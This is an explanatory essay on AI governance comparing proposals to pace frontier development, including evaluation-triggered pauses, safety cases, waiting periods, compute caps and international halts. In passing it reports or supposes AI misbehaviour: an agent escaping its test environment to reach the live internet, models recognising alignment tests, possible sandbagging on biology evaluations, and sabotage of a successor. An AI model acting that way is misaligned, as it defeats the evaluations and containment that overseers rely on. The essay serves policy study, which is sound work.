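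Who enforces the rules also matters. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that government regulators lack the knowledge for effective oversight. He prefers something like FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. That would bring in expertise but give the leading companies more of the influence that critics fear. The Toda Peace Institute would instead give authority over the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition of countries. Such a body would be much more difficult to create, though Anthropic would have a harder time capturing it.

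### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, more people would die during a slowdown, and they would not benefit from the safer models that came afterwards.

The discussion on ChinaTalk covered how an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and the pause delayed this by the full eighteen months, about 7.5 million more people would die, or just under 0.1% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worth that loss if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

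That is a low bar for someone who takes extinction seriously, as Lifland does. The same pause looks terrible to someone who expects at worst an expensive botnet that kills few people. People therefore disagree about whether the pause is worth its cost mostly because they disagree about the risk. The pause also has to prevent the disaster, since delaying the disaster by eighteen months would achieve far less.

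The figure of 7.5 million is probably too high for a pause of that length. New treatments still have to go through clinical trials, which a better model can shorten only so much. A pause on building stronger models would also leave the current ones in use, and Rodriguez argues that these could transform science and medicine on their own. If, as Mikhailov says, most businesses don't need the newest models, the wider economic cost would probably be modest too. His point applies less to medical research, where scientists may need the strongest model.

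Smaller measures have correspondingly smaller downsides. If Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, as Lifland estimates, it probably doesn't postpone cures by much more.

### The fear of a sudden jump

An older objection is that a pause could make AI more dangerous when it ends. In February 2023, a month before the open letter on pausing, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably make the final stages more gradual, because less unused computing power would have built up. Researchers call this build-up a compute overhang. *AI pause will likely backfire*, published later that year, also warned that a pause could replace gradual progress with a sudden leap.

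Suppose, for illustration, that every year the supply of chips doubles and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. If training stops for two years while everything else continues, the first model trained afterwards could use 36 times as much effective computing power as the last one before the pause. Evaluators used to increases of sixfold or less would face a model far outside their experience.

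One answer is to avoid a hard stop. In May 2023 OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on capability growth, under which development would continue and so would not need to restart. Rodriguez describes a slowly rising ceiling on computing power, which a regulator could also use to end a pause gradually. In the example, this ceiling would spread out the fourfold increase in chips. It would not hold back the ninefold gain from better methods unless it was low enough to offset them or the pause had also covered research. Lifland's proposed pause does cover research and development.

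The supply of chips might also grow more slowly during a pause, because companies that can't train larger models would have less reason to buy them. It would still grow, since those companies would want chips to serve customers.

The comparison has also changed since 2023. The original objection assumed that progress would be fairly smooth without interference, but if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, the sudden jump may come even without a pause. An overhang is still worth avoiding, but racing ahead no longer looks like a dependable way to avoid it.

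### What would remain if the objections succeeded

Most of these objections apply only to particular kinds of slowdown. Competition law rules out a private pact, capability limits are hard to apply because capability is hard to measure, and a sudden jump is mainly a risk if development stops abruptly and restarts all at once. The objection about regulatory capture depends on who writes the limits and whether they let rivals catch up. A domestic law that restricted large training runs, set the same ceiling for everyone and raised it gradually would avoid much of this criticism.

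The objections about China and the losses from delay are harder to address through the design of a slowdown, because they apply to any slowdown and grow with its length. They also depend the most on numbers, and nobody knows the most important ones: how far ahead the United States is, how much of China's progress depends on American work, and how likely a catastrophe is.

The China objection could rule out any slowdown by the United States without making evaluations more reliable. Astra would still have recognised about half of Apollo's tests, and laboratory trials would still take longer than the gap between models. The same is true of the objections that a pact would be illegal, unverifiable or self-serving. Someone who objects that delay would postpone the benefits of new models can argue that those benefits justify releasing models whose safety nobody has established, but that is an argument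 for accepting inadequate tests.

The sudden jump is different, because a badly planned pause could leave evaluators worse off than no pause. But avoiding the pause would only keep their task from getting harder, so opponents of a slowdown who want adequate evaluation still need another way to get it. Options include more staff, better access, secure test environments or an authority that can block a release, none of which requires China's consent.

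## Slowing when an evaluation fails, and slowing for a fixed time

An authority that can block a release needs rules for when to do so. Some proposed rules slow a developer down only if an evaluation goes badly, or if the developer can't show that its model is safe. Others impose a fixed delay or a fixed ceiling, however safe the model seems.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested tying a collective stop to the result of an evaluation. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe five steps:

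1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models as well.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach certain safety thresholds.

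Zuckerberg could accept the testing and the developer's own pause, because neither requires rivals to do anything. He would object to requiring rivals to stop too, which turns a unilateral delay into collective pacing. Developers stop each time a model fails an evaluation and otherwise continue, which is one of the main differences from a general moratorium.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models they had already released. Companies that joined the scheme therefore could not publish the weights of frontier models at all.

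Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of a pause after a failed evaluation. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any model it tested failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pause. A shared auditor might avoid some problems with competition law, because developers would learn of a failure from the auditor and not from a competitor.

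The scheme leaves two hard definitions open, one of which is what counts as failing. The bar should be high, because stopping several companies is a drastic step, but if it is too high, dangerous models will pass. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but those experts could still differ on which capabilities qualify.

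The other open question is which models count as similar. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking ability. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on any similar model after a failed hacking evaluation, so OpenAI would have lost much less ground by waiting. But similarity could depend on a model's size, architecture or training data, and companies keep much of that secret from each other.

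### Safety cases before training

Under coordinated pausing, work continues until somebody finds a danger. A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Before starting an activity, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that it is safe.

OpenAI's rules moved gradually in this direction. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 14 September 2026, Altman wrote that such frameworks had been useful but had focused mainly on finished models. He now wanted tools for safe development, such as OpenAI's practice of writing an explicit safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. Later that month, he told the UN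 Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, The Tribune reported.

A safety case for a training run might claim that the agent cannot leave its test environment, that a monitor would notice if it tried, and that staff would stop it in time. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. OpenAI's agent reached the live internet on 20 September, which disproved an assumption in the safety case for that run. A written case at least makes it easy to see which assumption was wrong, but this one did not keep the agent contained.

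OpenAI also wanted international standards to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such definitions exist, two companies can mean very different things by a safety case.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would put the duty to evaluate, and the power to act on the result, into federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises the five principles in his November essay:

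1. Companies assess the risks each time they train a new frontier model or start to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, mainly for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and threats to national security.
3. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period keeps a new model out of research on its successors for a time.
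5. The law deliberately paces the frontier. It could limit the computing power companies spend on improving capabilities, or it could prohibit them from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures.

Amodei prefers the prohibition for the fifth principle, with a regulatory agency setting the thresholds. He also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal training and internal use that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

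Lifland supports this power even though he expects officials to sometimes use it badly. He thinks it is better for a government to make contested judgements than for companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit. He objects to Amodei's preference for the prohibition over limits on computing power.

Amodei's plan would block bad models and also impose a waiting period on new, much more capable ones, even if they passed every test. Nobody would have to justify that delay case by case.

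### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that could rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. For the first capability threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so better predictions give a lower number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

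OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross some common limit until their ability to monitor models reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

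This proposal has an advantage over a test for particular dangers. Perplexity falls gradually during pre-training, so a developer can monitor it and stop training before it reaches the limit, without having to guess which dangerous abilities will appear.

But Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being nearly three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would probably have allowed GPT-5.2, including all the capabilities that reasoning had added. Developers held back by such a limit would also have a strong reason to put more effort into the later stages of training.

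The scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which its rivals cannot use, and developers divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection. An auditor could partly solve this by running the same secret text through every company's models and scoring them per character instead of per token.

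More important details are missing. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI also does not explain what would happen to a company that crossed the limit.

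### The case against waiting for a verdict

Westover published a critique of pacing by safety cases on the day Amodei's essay and OpenAI's statement came out. In the scheme he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that deploying a model is safe, and it halts development if they are not convinced.

Westover starts by imagining a magic box that is always right about whether a deployment would directly cause harm. He thinks it would still be a mistake to slow down only when the box gave a warning. One reason is that the box would not detect the theft of training methods. Another is that the warning may come too late. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than the driver expected.

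A laboratory trial with novices takes longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, so a company that kept training while waiting for the result could have the next model before it knew whether the current one was dangerous.

A promise to stop later is also hard for others to trust. Westover argues that a company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, shows rivals and foreign governments that it is serious. A company that waits for a bad result might stop with little warning, when there is no time left to negotiate.

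These objections are strongest against rules that apply only to release. OpenAI's safety cases come before training, and Amodei wants assessments both then and before internal use, so a slowdown could begin much earlier. But an assessment before training is partly a forecast, and neither plan makes theft a reason to slow down if the company's safety measures look adequate.

Westover's other main objection would apply even if the safety case were perfectly timed. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, which would be hard to write into a law or an industry standard. Two companies with similar models could get different answers for reasons unrelated to safety. In the worst case, companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

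He concedes that the scheme might also pause for too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits. The fear that auditors will approve everything and the fear that they will approve nothing both come from inconclusive tests. With such tests, who has the burden of proof matters more than the tests do. Auditors would approve almost everything if they had to prove danger, and almost nothing if the developer had to prove safety.

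Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, replies to the complaint that the science is immature. He thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades, and that companies should not wait for it. They should adopt rough commitments, try them out, and revise them when something goes wrong, much as they do with their products. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its rules, and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, than to complain that the first version lacks rigour.

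OpenAI's move from testing finished models to writing safety cases before training is an example of the learning he had in mind. But companies can also revise a rule by weakening it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its commitment to pause. People also have to survive a mistake to learn from it. The attack on Hugging Face did little enough damage for people to learn from it, but a first failure by a much more capable model might not.

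### The case for slowing only dangerous models

The best argument for rules triggered by evaluation is that a good one slows only the models that need it, while a fixed delay holds back a carefully built model for as long as a carelessly built one. Under such a rule, a developer that can show its model is safe can go ahead, so it has a reason to invest in alignment, monitoring and better tests.

In a post for Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues propose something similar for AI that automates AI research. They would first specify thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want any intervention to target only work that could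 lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

The value of this targeting depends on how well the evaluations distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Reviewers with good tests might block 8 of the 10 and wrongly block 9 of the 90 safe models. They would stop 17 models instead of delaying all 100, but two dangerous models would get through. If the tests contained no information and the reviewers blocked half of the models, they would stop on average 5 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, the same share of each group.

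Current tests fall somewhere between these cases. They are much more useful for measuring hacking ability, where a successful attack proves the ability, than for measuring a model's willingness to sabotage its developer when it thinks nobody is watching. A rule that blocks models for what they can do therefore has a better basis today than one that relies on showing what they would choose to do.

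### Waiting periods

A fixed waiting period requires less of evaluators than a slowdown triggered by a failed evaluation. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". An agency could extend it substantially, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.

UA.News reports that during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, staff may use the new model for safety, security and compliance work but not for research that advances capabilities. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says the company may lengthen the period over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

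The proposed length would also help evaluators. Ninety days is long enough for a well-staffed laboratory trial with novices, which takes about 11 weeks. It is also far longer than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra. Fourteen days would allow repeated alignment tests but not a laboratory trial. But the waiting period doesn't restrict release, so customers could be using the model while the trial was still running.

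Even this rule requires some judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one, and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. Somebody also has to decide when training ended, and Pachocki notes that progress in algorithms can blur the boundaries between training phases. A developer might even train an older model on the outputs of a new one and still call it the old model.

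The exemption for safety work may cause the most arguments. A better way to find broken training environments makes a model safer, but probably also makes the next model more capable. Embedded evaluators could easily use access records to check which staff had used a new model, but they would find it harder to establish what the work was for.

### What the delays add up to

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time these measures would gain. They forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher, despite its name, is as good as the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research and development. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

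| Measure | How often it applies | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | To every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pre-training | Once, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

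Waiting periods delay a company's research by much less than their total length, because the company continues the research with its older models. It loses only the extra speed that the newest model would have provided.

To estimate the total delay roughly, suppose AI makes a company's research v times as fast as it would be without AI, and v grows at a rate g as the models improve. With a waiting period W, the company always works at the speed its models allowed W earlier, so its research is slower by a fraction of about gW. As v grows from v₁ to v₂, the total delay comes to about W × ln(v₂/v₁).

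If AI makes research 1.8 times as fast at the start and 5 times as fast when it fully automates the work, the logarithm is about 1, and the rule delays full automation by about one waiting period. If research is 13 times as fast by the time AI automates white-collar work, the logarithm is about 2, and the delay is about two waiting periods. Lifland's estimates are fairly close to these, at about one waiting period for the automation of AI research and a little under two for white-collar work. The speeds of 5 and 13 are invented to match his estimates, so the agreement doesn't confirm them. The calculation does explain why the later milestone is delayed more, since by then the company has spent longer working with second-best models while the best ones improved quickly.

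A waiting period has the advantage of becoming more restrictive as recursive self-improvement speeds up. By the same formula, if AI's speedup of research rose only from 1.8 to 2.2 times, a 90-day wait would cause about 18 days of delay in total. The rule therefore comes close to meeting Fist and Khan's demand that a measure impose little burden if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.

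Anthropic's six-week delay slows progress so little because it happens once and affects only pre-training. The company's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given during those six weeks. If that help would have made progress about 6% faster, the delay loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress.

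The comparison also somewhat favors the 14-day wait, because Lifland assumes that the wait continues for years if necessary, while the six-week pre-training delay happens once. A company that delayed every pre-training run by six weeks would gain more time than his figure of 2 to 3 days.

The waiting-period estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might gain less time. An agency that used its power to lengthen the wait could gain more. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some incentive to find the moderate measures inadequate, though it also publishes a tool that anyone can use to explore the model's assumptions.

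### Older models and less computing power

Westover wants stricter rules until governments can negotiate something better. One option is to forbid companies from using any model made in the last six months for AI research. Another is to forbid the use of any model made after January 2026.

Under the rolling six-month lag, researchers in January 2028 could use models from July 2027, so AI would continue to speed up research, only later. The fixed cut-off would limit them to models from January 2026 for as long as the rule lasted. They could still build better software around those models, but each new generation would no longer help create the next one. The cut-off would also be simpler to enforce, because an inspector could work from a fixed list of permitted models.

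A third option is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Westover suggests a ceiling of zero, or of 10% of what they were using at the end of 2026. Unlike a ceiling on the size of each training run, this would also slow the small experiments that lead to more efficient methods. It would slow research done by AI systems too, because they need chips to test their ideas, however quickly they produce them.

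Such a ceiling slows a company less than one might expect from the percentage if progress depends on multiplying computing power rather than adding to it. Suppose research computing grows fourfold every year. Cutting it by half then sets a company back six months, and cutting it to 10% sets it back about 20 months. But if the ceiling stays fixed, the delay grows each year, because the computing power the company would otherwise have had keeps growing.

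ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses similar reasoning to argue that limits on computing or on AI-assisted research would substantially reduce the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. It estimates that the lead is six to seven months, and would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Delaying releases would reduce the lead even less, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. A rule that only blocks releases is therefore easier to reconcile with competition against China than a limit on research, though it would not restrict companies' internal use of their models.

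Lifland and Westover favour a limit on computing because an official can enforce it without judging whether a model is safe. The advantage of the prohibition Amodei prefers is that a company with good enough safety measures can continue.

### An international halt

The strictest proposals would stop the development of more capable models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft global moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the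 United States and China.

The coalition would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models.

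Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The time needed to train a model on 16 chips helps explain why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold, above which training requires approval, and about four years to reach the upper one, above which it is forbidden.

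Better methods could make models of the permitted size more dangerous, so the coalition would also restrict research into AI algorithms. It would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers as well as by monitoring chips. The research restrictions may be the hardest part to accept, since they would make some scientific work illegal, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

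Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement.

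The AI Futures Project's Plan A is shorter and milder. The United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years while the industry prepared for safe development. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan is more optimistic about the economy than critics allow, but that it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set politics and greed aside.

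A halt can begin without a verdict on any particular model, but someone has to judge when it is safe to end it. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed halt in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. After years of restricted AI research, evaluators would have no experience with models close to superintelligence on which to base that judgment. A pause with an end date avoids this difficulty, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem that justified it.

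### One model under each rule

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027, and its safety evaluation is inconclusive. The model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, and its chains of thought are short. Testers see no sabotage, but the model recognises about half of the alignment tests as tests. On questions about dangerous biology it scores just below the level that would require stronger safeguards, and nobody can rule out that it did badly on purpose.

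| Rule | Release | Use in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Allowed, since the model has not failed | Allowed |
| Safety case | Depends on how much proof the auditor demands | Depends on how much proof the auditor demands |
| Power to block unacceptable risks | Allowed unless an agency judges the risk unacceptable | Allowed unless an agency judges the risk unacceptable |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Allowed at once | Allowed from 15 March |
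| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Allowed at once | Allowed from 30 April to 30 May |
| Ban on models made after January 2026 | Allowed | Forbidden while the rule lasts |
| Cap on research computing | Allowed | Allowed within the cap |

OpenAI's limit would depend on the model's perplexity. The company could continue pre-training until it was about to cross the limit. To go further, it would have to show that it could monitor the model, and with chains of thought like these it probably couldn't. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the company could not have trained a model of this size.

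Coordinated pausing handles inconclusive results badly because it was designed for models that clearly fail. Its supporters could count an inconclusive result as a failure, but then a single model that recognised too many tests would make several companies pause until someone invented better tests. Few developers would join such a scheme voluntarily.

The auditor of a safety case can accept it for some uses and refuse it for others, which is better than accepting or refusing it outright. She could, for example, accept it for giving the model to customers with hacking help blocked and every action monitored, but refuse it for unsupervised work on the company's own code. This requires less certainty than a verdict on the model as a whole, but it exposes her to pressure from a company that insists its use is narrow enough.

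Suppose the model would sabotage its successor if it had the chance. A refusal by the auditor would prevent this for as long as she maintained it, whereas a 90-day wait would delay it until 30 May at the latest, unless the evaluators found the problem first. If the model is harmless, the wait slows the company's research somewhat for up to three months. A refusal could set the research back much further, since nobody can say when the tests will improve enough to clear the model.

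The wait is most useful if the evaluators run more tests during it. They could finish a trial with novices by the middle of May, which would largely settle how much the model helps beginners in the laboratory, whatever its score on the multiple-choice questions. They could also repeat the alignment tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, though this might not reveal an intention to sabotage. If the results are still inconclusive on 30 May, the agency must decide whether to extend the wait. It will face the same question of proof that the auditor faced in March, but with three more months of evidence.
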